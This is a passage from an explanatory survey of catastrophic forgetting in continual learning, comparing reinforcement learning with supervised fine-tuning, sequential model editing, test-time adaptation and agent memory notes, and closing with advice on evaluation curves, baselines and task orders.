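Both trained models always answer correctly. The one in the middle column has kept the starting model's relative preference between the two correct answers, so it diverges from the starting model as little as a model that makes no mistakes can. Reinforcement learning tends towards such solutions because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives sometimes, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answer more likely however rare it was before. *RL's Razor* connects divergence to forgetting through a correlation, in which models that diverged more from the starting model also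 forgot more.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared two models trained with the same teacher on one new task, a single set of programming problems. Three other tests measured general abilities. The model that learned on its own answers did better on the new task and forgot less than the one that imitated the teacher's answers.

A weak point in the argument is that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task's questions and still change a lot on other questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection and prove a limit based on the old task's questions instead:

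loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2).

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 0 or 1 and has at most 200 tokens. If D is 0.0001, the model's score on the old task can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If D is 0.01, the limit rises to 100 percentage points.

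The limit also gets weaker over a sequence, because small divergences during each task can add up to a large one. For small changes, D grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. If 30 tasks each moved the weights equally far in the same direction, D would be 900 times as large as after one task, and the limit on the loss would be 30 times as large. If the directions were instead perpendicular, and the old task were equally sensitive to each, the limit would still be about 5.5 times as large.

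Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that process both images and text on five tasks in turn: medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models still forgot catastrophically. A common penalty on divergence, calculated on the new task's data, didn't reduce the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues suspect that forgetting looked mild in some earlier studies because the datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which might have seen them in pretraining. They also criticize a study that drew its conclusions from a single jigsaw task.

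Their own method marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalizes later changes to them. It reduced forgetting over the five tasks, but the set of protected weights grows with every task, so a longer sequence might leave too few unprotected weights for learning new tasks.

### Supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reply that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from the settings researchers chose, especially the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update).

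They repeated an experiment from the SDFT paper in which a 7-billion-parameter model learns one new task, choosing software tools and the right inputs for them. Reducing both settings lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's general abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is an average difference of one question. They also repeated a one-task experiment from *Retaining by Doing*. There, a different supervised setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss of general abilities.

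Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with SDFT on three new tasks, each learned separately. They chose the settings that gave the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on nine kinds of general ability. The last column shows the largest gain each method achieved with a loss of at most 3 points.

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task, in points | Loss of general abilities, in points | Best gain with a loss of 3 points or less |
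|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 18.5 |

The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT did clearly better on US bar exam questions. It also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, although it had twice as many combinations of settings to choose from. Neither method reliably preserved general ability when the researchers chose settings only by performance on the new task. On chemistry, the supervised setting with the highest gain added 2.2 points but lost 7.1 more points of general ability.

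These results are compatible with the divergence argument, because smaller updates may also keep a model's behaviour close to where it started. But they undermine the claim that only on-policy training allows a model to learn without forgetting. How far the weights move doesn't seem to explain why some runs forgot catastrophically and others didn't. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance and found no clear difference between the two groups.

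They also cite earlier work that connects forgetting with the learning rate, such as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) by Marek and others, which also covers model capacity and replay of text that the model generates.

Many developers train models on demonstrations first and then with reinforcement learning. *TSRL* (2026), a study of language models that act as agents, warns that the supervised phase may cause forgetting that reinforcement learning can't fully repair. Skipping the supervised phase also has a drawback, because reinforcement learning usually needs far more interaction with the environment.

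The sequences in this dispute are short. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use. With aggressive settings for the second task, the model trained by supervised fine-tuning reached 64.3% on tool use but forgot much of the chemistry. With gentler settings, it learned both tasks and retained the chemistry about as well as the model trained with SDFT. The original experiment also included a medical task, but the data for it were unavailable.

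They also report a three-task run (chemistry, tool use and the bar exam) in which supervised fine-tuning didn't cause catastrophic forgetting, but show no SDFT run for comparison. They leave to future work how to choose settings across a sequence of tasks, where good settings for one task may be poor for the next.

### From four text tasks to fifteen

In a standard four-task benchmark, a model classifies encyclopedia entries, product reviews, questions and news articles. The next table shows the average accuracy after the last task that Lu and colleagues reported for T5-large, a language model from 2020.

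| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training of all weights | 18.9% | 24.9% | 41.7% | 28.5% |
| Naive training with LoRA | 44.6% | 32.7% | 53.7% | 43.7% |
| EWC | 48.7% | 47.7% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Replay | 55.2% | 56.9% | 61.3% | 57.8% |
| MoRAM | 77.4% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Joint training | – | – | – | 80.0% |

MoRAM, the researchers' own method, adds a set of very small adapters for each task and activates only the few that best match the input. Orders 1 and 2 differ only in the order of the last two tasks. Swapping them raised accuracy by 6 points when the researchers trained all the weights and lowered it by 12 points when they used LoRA. Differences this large mean that testing a single order could easily mislead someone comparing the two training methods.

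The longer version of the benchmark has 15 tasks, again in three orders. Lu and colleagues report that MoRAM had the best average accuracy of the continual learning methods and came close to joint training. But many of the 15 tasks require the same skills. In four, the model judges whether a review or other text is positive or negative. In three others it identifies the text's topic, and in another three it judges how two sentences relate logically. A model that learns to judge film reviews after product reviews is partly rehearsing an old task, so 15 unrelated tasks would probably be harder to retain.

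TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks, is more varied, and includes Chinese social media posts, meeting summaries, computer code, arithmetic and simplified German news. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a way of combining on-policy data with replay. After training on each task, the model answers questions from earlier tasks. A scoring program keeps the best answers, and the method mixes them with the next task's data for ordinary supervised training.

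| Method | Average final score | Backward transfer, in points | Final score on meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive supervised training | 55.0 | −13.9 | 59.2 |
| Replay of original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 | 59.7 |
| SDFT | 61.2 | −1.0 | 27.8 |
| On-policy replay | 65.5 | −2.3 | 63.8 |

The table gives results for one model with 7 billion parameters, and two other models showed the same pattern. SDFT forgot least, but it scored far lower on meeting summaries. On three tasks that require a large change in behaviour, its training error levelled off early. Chen and colleagues think the teacher limits the model on such tasks. A test of forgetting alone would have ranked SDFT first without showing how poorly it learned to summarize meetings.

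Replaying the model's own answers (on-policy replay) helped only when those answers were good. In a version with more replay, Chen and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones, and backward transfer worsened from −0.65 to −3.47. Replaying the original answers gave −1.37. It also gave a slightly higher final score than on-policy replay, 66.1 against 65.9, so the benefit of on-policy replay depended on how little the model could replay.

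The replay budget in the table is 1% of the 5,000 training examples for each new task, so on-policy replay has 50 old examples to divide among all earlier tasks. That is about seven for each earlier task by the eighth task, and it would be about one for every two earlier tasks by the 100th.

All methods in the experiment used the same learning rate and a batch size of 128. Joshi and colleagues' objection applies here, since naive supervised training might have forgotten less with gentler settings. LoRA alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In Lu and colleagues' TRACE results for Llama-2-7B, naive training with LoRA lost 18.5 points on earlier tasks and ended with an average score of 34.3%. The same model scored 38.9% with no training, using only examples in its prompt.

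### Up to thirty robot tasks

In robotics, reinforcement learning combined with LoRA has led to little forgetting over longer task sequences. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. The main experiments use three suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a robot learning benchmark, so these sequences had at most ten tasks. The model trained on the tasks one after another, without any method to prevent forgetting.

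| Task suite | Success before training | After training on each task in turn | After joint training | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 1.0 |
| Long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | −2.4 |

Success on tasks outside the training sequence also rose, by 3 to 6 points. EWC scored lower than naive training on all three suites because its penalty made new tasks harder to learn.

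To find out why the model forgot so little, Hu and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time on the spatial suite. Forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 78.7 when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and to 40.9 when they kept reinforcement learning but trained all the weights. With a small network of 12 million parameters, forgetting was 11.4 points, but the final success rate was only 13.1%, so there was little performance left to lose.

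On-policy training was therefore not enough by itself to prevent forgetting. *MEAL* provides similar evidence, since its small networks also learned from their own behaviour and still forgot heavily under naive training.

The reply by Joshi and colleagues makes the supervised result harder to interpret. A loss of 78.7 points is far larger than any difference between methods in their experiments, but a supervised run with a lower learning rate might have lost much less.

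Hu and colleagues explain each part of the recipe separately. In a large model, the new task's gradients mostly point in directions that hardly affect pretrained abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the gradients and the directions that do affect those abilities was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. As for LoRA, full training changed some layers far more than others, and Hu and colleagues suggest that these uneven changes overwrite old knowledge. LoRA's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from restricting the number of directions in which the weights can change, since a version with nearly as many directions per layer as full training forgot only 0.6 points.

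Reinforcement learning also gives the model little new information. Each attempt in these tasks ends in success or failure, which provides at most one bit, whereas a demonstration specifies every movement. If forgetting is low partly because the model has little to absorb, the result may not extend to tasks that require a great deal of new knowledge. All three suites were also partly familiar to the model, which succeeded in more than half of its attempts before training, so reinforcement learning had many successes to reinforce.

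Hu and colleagues then combined the suites into a sequence of 30 tasks and report that the model retained them well. This appears to be the only test of on-policy training on a large pretrained model over dozens of tasks. The result supports the claim that on-policy training can preserve many skills, at least when the tasks share a robot and the instructions identify each task. It doesn't show that on-policy data are necessary over such a sequence, because the comparison with supervised fine-tuning covers only the spatial suite. A stronger test would run both methods on the same 30 or more varied tasks, with settings chosen to balance learning and retention.

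### Forgetting within a single training run

Training data can change within a single task, which a count of tasks doesn't show. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that language models lose skills during reinforcement learning even when the set of questions never changes. The model learns from answers it generates itself, so its training data shift as it changes. The method they used also gets no signal from a question when the model's answers are all right or all wrong, so the questions that contribute to learning change too.

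An average score can hide these losses. For each question, Shen and colleagues compare the success rate at the start, at its best and now. They define

- attained gain = best success rate so far − success rate at the start
- unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − current success rate.

The overall improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss, averaged over questions. If success on a question goes from 10% to 70% and then to 40%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30, and the improvement is 30. The unrecovered loss is the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues, applied to single questions instead of tasks.

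The losses can be large. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, with and without replay of its own earlier correct solutions.

| Training | Attained gain, in points | Unrecovered loss, in points | Improvement, in points | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 17.5 | 10.7 | 34.4% |
| With replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 17.6 | 41.3% |

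Without replay, the model lost more than half of what it had gained. The gains and losses in both rows may be inflated because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but the final success rates don't have this problem. Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight combinations of model and subject. The exception was a set of number puzzles on which the model stopped improving early under standard training, so it had little improvement to lose.

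Forgetting itself seems to have stopped the learning on those puzzles. If a model gives eight answers to each question, and each answer has a 5% chance of being right, it has a 34% chance of getting at least one right. If its success rate per answer falls to 0.1%, that chance drops below 1%, and it will rarely have a correct answer to reinforce. Standard training ended with a success rate of 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay. Dohare and colleagues' simulated robot had a similar problem when it forgot how to walk on an unchanging floor and couldn't relearn.

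To isolate the effect of the shifting data, Shen and colleagues saved successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training of two copies of the model, one in the original order and one in random order. The original order caused a larger unrecovered loss in all six comparisons and a lower final success rate in four. In the most extreme case, a model learning to program had an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the random one.

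On-policy training can therefore cause forgetting as well as limit it. A model trained on its own answers doesn't shift abruptly towards unfamiliar ones, but it also gets no further training on solutions it has stopped producing. A penalty on divergence from the starting model doesn't fully solve this, because it protects only the abilities the model started with. In a sequence of tasks, the model could keep its pretrained abilities but lose the skills it learned from the first few tasks.

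## Damage from many small updates to facts, weights and memories

Some systems change in steps much smaller than a task. A developer may correct one fact in a language model, an image classifier may adjust itself to each batch of pictures, and an AI assistant may write itself a note after each job. A single step usually does no visible harm and often helps, but hundreds or thousands of them can leave the system worse than at the start.

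### Writing one fact into a model

Model editing changes a fact in a language model without retraining it. After an election, for example, a developer may want a new answer to "The president of the United States is". Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, first look for the layers that most influence such answers. Part of each layer works like a lookup table. It turns the text into a vector k, called a key, and multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get a value, v = Wk, which carries information about the subject. An edit then takes three steps:

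1. Record the key k that the model produces at the last word of the subject, here "States".
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the new answer as likely as possible.
3. Change W so that it turns k into v, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

If the other keys are spread evenly in all directions, the third step is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖².

The output for another key k′ then changes by (v − Wk) · (kᵀk′)/‖k‖². Outputs for keys perpendicular to k don't change, and outputs for any others gain a small error. This is the same projection as in the linear model of forgetting, so the errors can add up in the same way.

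ROME edits one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several. Researchers had mostly tested such methods one edit at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made long series of edits to the same model. Their edits inserted false statements, such as a new twin city for Porto, and they never edited the same subject twice.

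With ROME, almost every new edit to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its scores on four language tests declined. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits, fail the language tests and become unable to learn new facts. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many facts, and the decline stayed gradual until about 1,400 edits.

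ROME and MEMIT collapse for different reasons. When Gupta and colleagues applied ROME's "disabling edits" to a fresh model, each one ruined it immediately and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Testing many edits separately would therefore have exposed this fault without a long sequence. If one edit in 500 is disabling, a run of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one. The edit that broke the model under MEMIT did no such damage when it came first, so that collapse depended on the earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues think the edited layers drift until the rest of the network, which hasn't changed, can no longer use their output.

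### From thousands of edits to millions

Newer methods last longer, though the gains depend on how researchers apply the edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits one at a time to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that also protects earlier edits, both failed within about the first 2,000. But the model worked well when they applied all 10,000 edits to the original weights in one batch.

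They then derived a one-at-a-time rule that gives the same result as the batch after every edit. It keeps a fixed-size running summary of all earlier keys and calculates each new key and value from a saved copy of the original model. They also proved limits on how far the weights can drift.

| Treatment of earlier edits | Limit on drift after t edits grows with | Limit after 10,000 edits, relative to one edit |
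|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | t | 10,000 times |
| Protects them | 1 + log t | About 10 times |
| Matches a single batch | Nothing | The same |

The limits assume that the keys and the requested changes stay below a fixed size. In practice both can grow with the weights, so larger weights can lead to larger edits, which enlarge the weights further. This feedback may explain why gradual drift ends in sudden collapse. In one experiment, a model edited with a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits performed well until about 6,000 edits, when its weights grew sharply and its performance fell.

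The next table shows how the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT performed on Qwen3-8B.

| Score, in % | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts recalled | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Edited facts recalled when reworded | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Answers to unrelated prompts preserved | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |

The model didn't collapse, but most answers that should have stayed the same had already changed after 1,000 edits. On a second dataset, the method preserved more of such answers, about 38%. The method matches batch editing exactly only when it edits a single layer or treats each layer independently.

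Other methods have worked over many more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 500,000 edits to each of three models. Accuracy on the edited facts was 25–39% before editing, and rose to 71–75% with their method, StableEdit, and 66–72% with an earlier method, UltraEdit. They also ran sequences of up to 2 million edits. In a separate test, general language scores stayed close to their original levels through 30,000 edits.

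These totals count facts, and each update to the weights contained 100 of them, so half a million edits took 5,000 updates, fewer than in the one-at-a-time experiment. Batching may also explain why Llama still recalled 86% of the facts in one dataset after AlphaEdit made 20,000 edits in 200 updates, even though AlphaEdit had failed by about 2,000 single edits. But Mistral, a model of similar size, scored zero on the same data after editing with AlphaEdit.

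Ma and colleagues also found that early edits can help later ones. When they skipped the first half of a sequence, the edits in the second half worked less well. StableEdit and UltraEdit rescale each edit's gradient using the average and spread of all the gradients so far, and these estimates improve as edits accumulate. The rescaling limits the size of updates and keeps them nearly perpendicular to one another. Without it, StableEdit's accuracy on one dataset fell from 79% to 39%, which was the accuracy before any editing. A test with only a few edits would underestimate how well such a method works.

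Two other studies from January 2026 address collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes it to distortion of the strongest directions in the pretrained weight matrices, and filters out changes that interfere with them. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) retests the earliest edits after 10,000 edits and reports that its method retains them better than earlier methods do.

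### Adapting to inputs without labels

In test-time adaptation, a model continues to adjust its weights while in use, without anyone telling it the right answers. An image classifier might adapt to fog or a dusty lens in this way. A common method, Tent, makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Entropy is zero whenever the model is certain, whether it is right or wrong, so the method can also reinforce mistakes.

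Researchers used to test these methods on a stream of 750,000 images that went through 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, one after another. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which each corruption blends gradually into the next while the difficulty stays constant. Their method, RDumb, adapts like an existing method, ETA, but restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates. The table shows average accuracy over each stream.

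| Accuracy, in % | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the short stream, ETA more than doubled the accuracy of the unadapted model and showed no sign of trouble. On the long stream of medium difficulty, its accuracy was about 1%. The unadapted model scored about the same on both streams, so the long one was not much harder to begin with, though the smoother transitions could still have contributed to ETA's low accuracy.

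EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on the short stream and prevented collapse on the long ones, but only for some networks. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, EATA was more accurate than the unadapted model on the short stream (44.4% against 40.1%) but less accurate on the long stream of medium difficulty (38.5% against 42.0%), where RDumb scored 50.2%.

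Resetting works because these models adapt quickly and deteriorate slowly. ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 200 updates, then declined more slowly than it had risen, so a reset every 1,000 updates loses little accuracy. In a separate test to choose the interval, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates, 46.4% with one every 2,000 and 42.1% with one every 125. Monitoring the size of the weights would not have been a good substitute for regular resets, because Press and colleagues found that the weights grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed.

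The problem persists in newer methods. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found it with several kinds of image change, such as artistic renderings, and in methods whose training targets come from a slowly updated average of the model, which should be more stable. The study also criticizes RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after every reset, which could be dangerous in a system that must always be reliable. The study's own method performs about as well without resets.

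### How written notes forget

Many AI agents learn by keeping notes while their weights stay fixed, so new training can't overwrite old knowledge. But the agent can still become unable to use that knowledge. Suppose an office assistant has noted "Send invoices to Anna, except those over €5,000". When it later summarizes its notes, it may shorten this to "Send invoices to Anna" and lose the exception. If it keeps the full note but writes hundreds of others about invoices, a search may no longer find the right one. Or the search may return a similar note about another client, which uses up limited prompt space and leads the assistant to do the wrong thing.

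*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses for eight ways of keeping notes, using coding, mathematics and other tasks. Most of these methods raised average accuracy. But when the researchers retested earlier questions with later versions of the notes, forgetting generally increased with the number of updates in between. New notes often helped with recent questions, but this benefit tended to fade or fluctuate with further updates. One method that keeps only the latest examples did worse on old questions after it dropped their examples.

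Part of the measured increase in forgetting may be noise. Like Chaudhry and colleagues, Dong and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier result, which noise can inflate. If a model always has a 70% chance of answering correctly, independently each time, this measure shows 21 points of forgetting after two tests and 30 after five, even though the model hasn't changed. The fading benefit is stronger evidence because it is measured by comparing only two results at a time.

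Repeated rewriting can also damage notes when the tasks stay the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. As with edited facts, processing everything together worked much better. When GPT-5.4 wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

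In another experiment, agents could inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps.

| Accuracy, in % | Without notes | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with a higher score than it had without notes. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped unrelated experiences together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly narrow lessons from repetitive tasks. Keeping the original records of past attempts helped. Agents that could choose what to keep usually kept these records, and were twice as accurate as agents forced to turn everything into general lessons.

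A two-task experiment supports the opposite choice. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026), an agent practised putting objects in places in a simulated household, then putting *clean* objects in places. Full records of the first task lowered success on the second by 9.5 points because they left out the cleaning step, while short, general lessons raised it by 6.5 points. This is compatible with the longer experiments, where the damage came mainly from repeatedly rewriting lessons. But someone who saw only the two-task result might choose general lessons for a system that would later damage them through repeated rewriting.

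Sorting notes by type of task can prevent some wrong retrievals. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair tasks in 27 random orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, average performance with sorted notes was 0.063 higher than with one shared set and 0.055 higher than with notes that never changed. The shared set therefore performed slightly worse than the unchanging notes.

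### Why arbitrary task lists hide differences between memories

A long list of tasks tests a memory only if something in the earlier tasks is useful later. Otherwise, even a perfect memory can't raise the score, and it will look much like a poor one. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary task lists with lists they designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning.

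The ordinary lists barely distinguished between memory designs, while the designed lists showed more clearly which memory designs helped agents learn. The ordinary lists still helped detect harm, since notes sometimes made performance on them worse. The designed lists measure what a memory can do when there is something to reuse, but they are less informative about how often that happens in real work.

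### Resets and anchors

The three kinds of system differ in what builds up and in how much a reset throws away.

| | Edited facts | Test-time adaptation | Written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What accumulates | Drift in the edited layers | Changes based on the model's own unchecked predictions | Distorted, irrelevant or hard-to-find notes |
| Usual course | Gradual loss, then sudden collapse | Quick gain, then decline below the unadapted model | Early gain, then uneven decline |
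| What a full reset loses | Every edit | About 200 updates of adaptation | Everything in the notes |
| What the system can return to | Original weights and a summary of all edits | Original weights | Records of past attempts |

A simple reset suits test-time adaptation because adjustments to past conditions, such as yesterday's fog, matter little today. Edits and notes are meant to last, so the system should instead keep an anchor, a fixed original from which it can work out its current state. The batch-equivalent editor uses the original weights as its anchor, and an agent can rewrite its notes from the full records. A penalty on weight changes is a weaker anchor, as EATA's failure with the vision transformer showed.

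For agents, starting a fresh session for each task is a form of reset. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, measured how agents perform without it, in sessions of up to 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their fresh-session scores on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three wrote 20–60% less text per task, partly because they reused earlier work. Reuse also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and reused it in later tasks without checking for more. Runs whose scripts had a fixed cut-off succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything.

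A system can preserve the full history, but the model shouldn't necessarily read all of it every time. When Froger and colleagues let coding agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of their session in context instead of summarizing it earlier, all three models did worse. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1.

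## How to test continual learning

Few experimenters have the compute to train every method on hundreds of tasks. But many misleading results come from what they record, compare and tune, and changing these takes much less compute than running longer sequences.

### Curves instead of endpoints

A single score at the end of a sequence doesn't show whether forgetting has levelled off or is still growing. If the score is average accuracy, it also doesn't separate forgetting from a loss of learning ability, since both lower it. A better report plots two curves against the number of tasks, one for the accuracy lost on old tasks and one for the accuracy on each new task right after training. In a sequence of 100 tasks, testing every task only after tasks 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 takes 700 tests instead of 10,000 and still shows the shape of the forgetting curve.

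Experimenters can fit a curve to the first tasks, write down what it predicts and check the prediction on later ones. Suppose accuracy on the first task has fallen by 10 points after six tasks and by 16 after 11. The levelling-off curve that Shan and colleagues found in very wide networks fits these numbers if each further block of five tasks adds 0.6 times as much loss as the block before. The total then approaches

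10 + 6 + 3.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 points.

A power curve, in which doubling the number of later tasks always multiplies the loss by 1.6, fits the same two measurements exactly.

| Tasks learned | Loss on task 1, levelling-off curve | Loss on task 1, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 21 | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| 41 | 24.6 | 41.0 |
| 101 | 25.0 | 76.2 |

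The two curves are still less than 4 points apart after 21 tasks, but 16 points apart after 41. The predictions are also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the loss after 11 tasks were 15 or 17 points instead of 16, the limit of the levelling-off curve would be 20 or 33 points. It is therefore safer to fit several kinds of curve and report the range of their predictions.

A curve fitted to early results can't predict damage that starts later. After 30 tasks in the multilingual experiment, the four largest language models had not yet begun to lose plasticity, so a curve fitted to those tasks would have missed the later decline. Such a run supports only the conclusion that there was no decline within 30 tasks. Rare collapses are also easy to miss. If every task had a 3% chance of ruining the network, about one run in 20 would still get through 100 tasks unharmed.

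Some problems of long task sequences can be made to appear sooner. Smaller networks tend to lose plasticity earlier, and a smaller store of replay examples holds fewer per task. A store of 200 examples is down to ten per task after 20 tasks, while a store of 2,000 reaches that point after 200. A test with the smaller store shows how well replay works with so few examples, but it doesn't reproduce other effects of a long sequence, such as growing weights.

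### Reference points at equal cost

A method's score means little without comparisons, and leaving one out can lead to a specific mistake.

| Reference point | What it measures | Mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | How much the tasks interfere without protection | Crediting a method for an easy sequence |
| A fresh network for each task | How well a network can learn each task by itself | Mistaking harder late tasks for lost plasticity |
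| Joint training | How well one network can do all the tasks | Mistaking a lack of capacity for forgetting |
| Periodic resets | What starting again would achieve | Preferring a complicated method to a restart |

These comparisons can require very different amounts of compute. If training on one task takes one unit, naive training on 100 tasks takes 100 units, and so does a single round of joint training at the end. Retraining from scratch on all the data so far after every task takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units. Retraining only after every tenth task, and training normally on the others, takes 640. If limited to 100 units, the network with resets would get less than a sixth of that training. A table of accuracies alone doesn't show these differences, so an experimenter can give every method the same amount of compute or plot accuracy against compute.

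Comparisons between methods should also account for memory. The 20 million numbers that EWC adds to a network with 10 million weights take up about 80 megabytes at the usual precision. The same space would hold about 26,000 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images, more than half of the training set. Comparing EWC with replay that stores 2,000 images therefore gives EWC much more memory. This may still be the right comparison if privacy rules limit how many images a developer can keep.

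### How many orders to test

Researchers who test image classifiers on new classes usually try three to five random class orders and report the average and spread. To see how well this works, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, made a problem small enough to test every order. They divided six CIFAR-100 classes into three tasks of two, which allows

6! / (2! · 2! · 2!) = 90

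orders. They then compared the full range of final accuracy with the range from three random orders, and with the range from their own method of choosing three, called EDGE.

| Accuracy, in % | All 90 orders | Three random orders | Three orders chosen by EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |
| L2P | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
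| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |

EWC's accuracy varied by 26.5 points across all the orders but by only 1.3 points in the random sample. The sample also made EWC's worst case look better than DER's, although DER's true minimum was higher. Order hardly mattered for RanPAC, which starts from a pretrained model, so three orders were enough.

Three random orders have only a 27% chance of including any of the worst nine out of 90, so EDGE uses two extreme orders and one random one. To build the extreme orders, it estimates how similar the classes are from their names, using CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Neighbouring tasks are as similar as possible in one order, which should be easy, and as different as possible in the other, which should be hard. Similar classes, such as apples and pears, are in different tasks in the easy order and in the same task in the hard order.

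EDGE usually came closer to the true extremes than random orders did, but its lowest score for DER was almost 10 points above the true minimum, further away than the lowest score from random orders. It also relies on sequences being easier when neighbouring tasks are similar, which was true for most but not all of the methods tested. Nguyen and colleagues, who isolated the effect of order by rearranging the same tasks, found little or no such effect. EDGE also changes which classes belong to each task, so its hard order may contain harder tasks as well as less similar neighbours.

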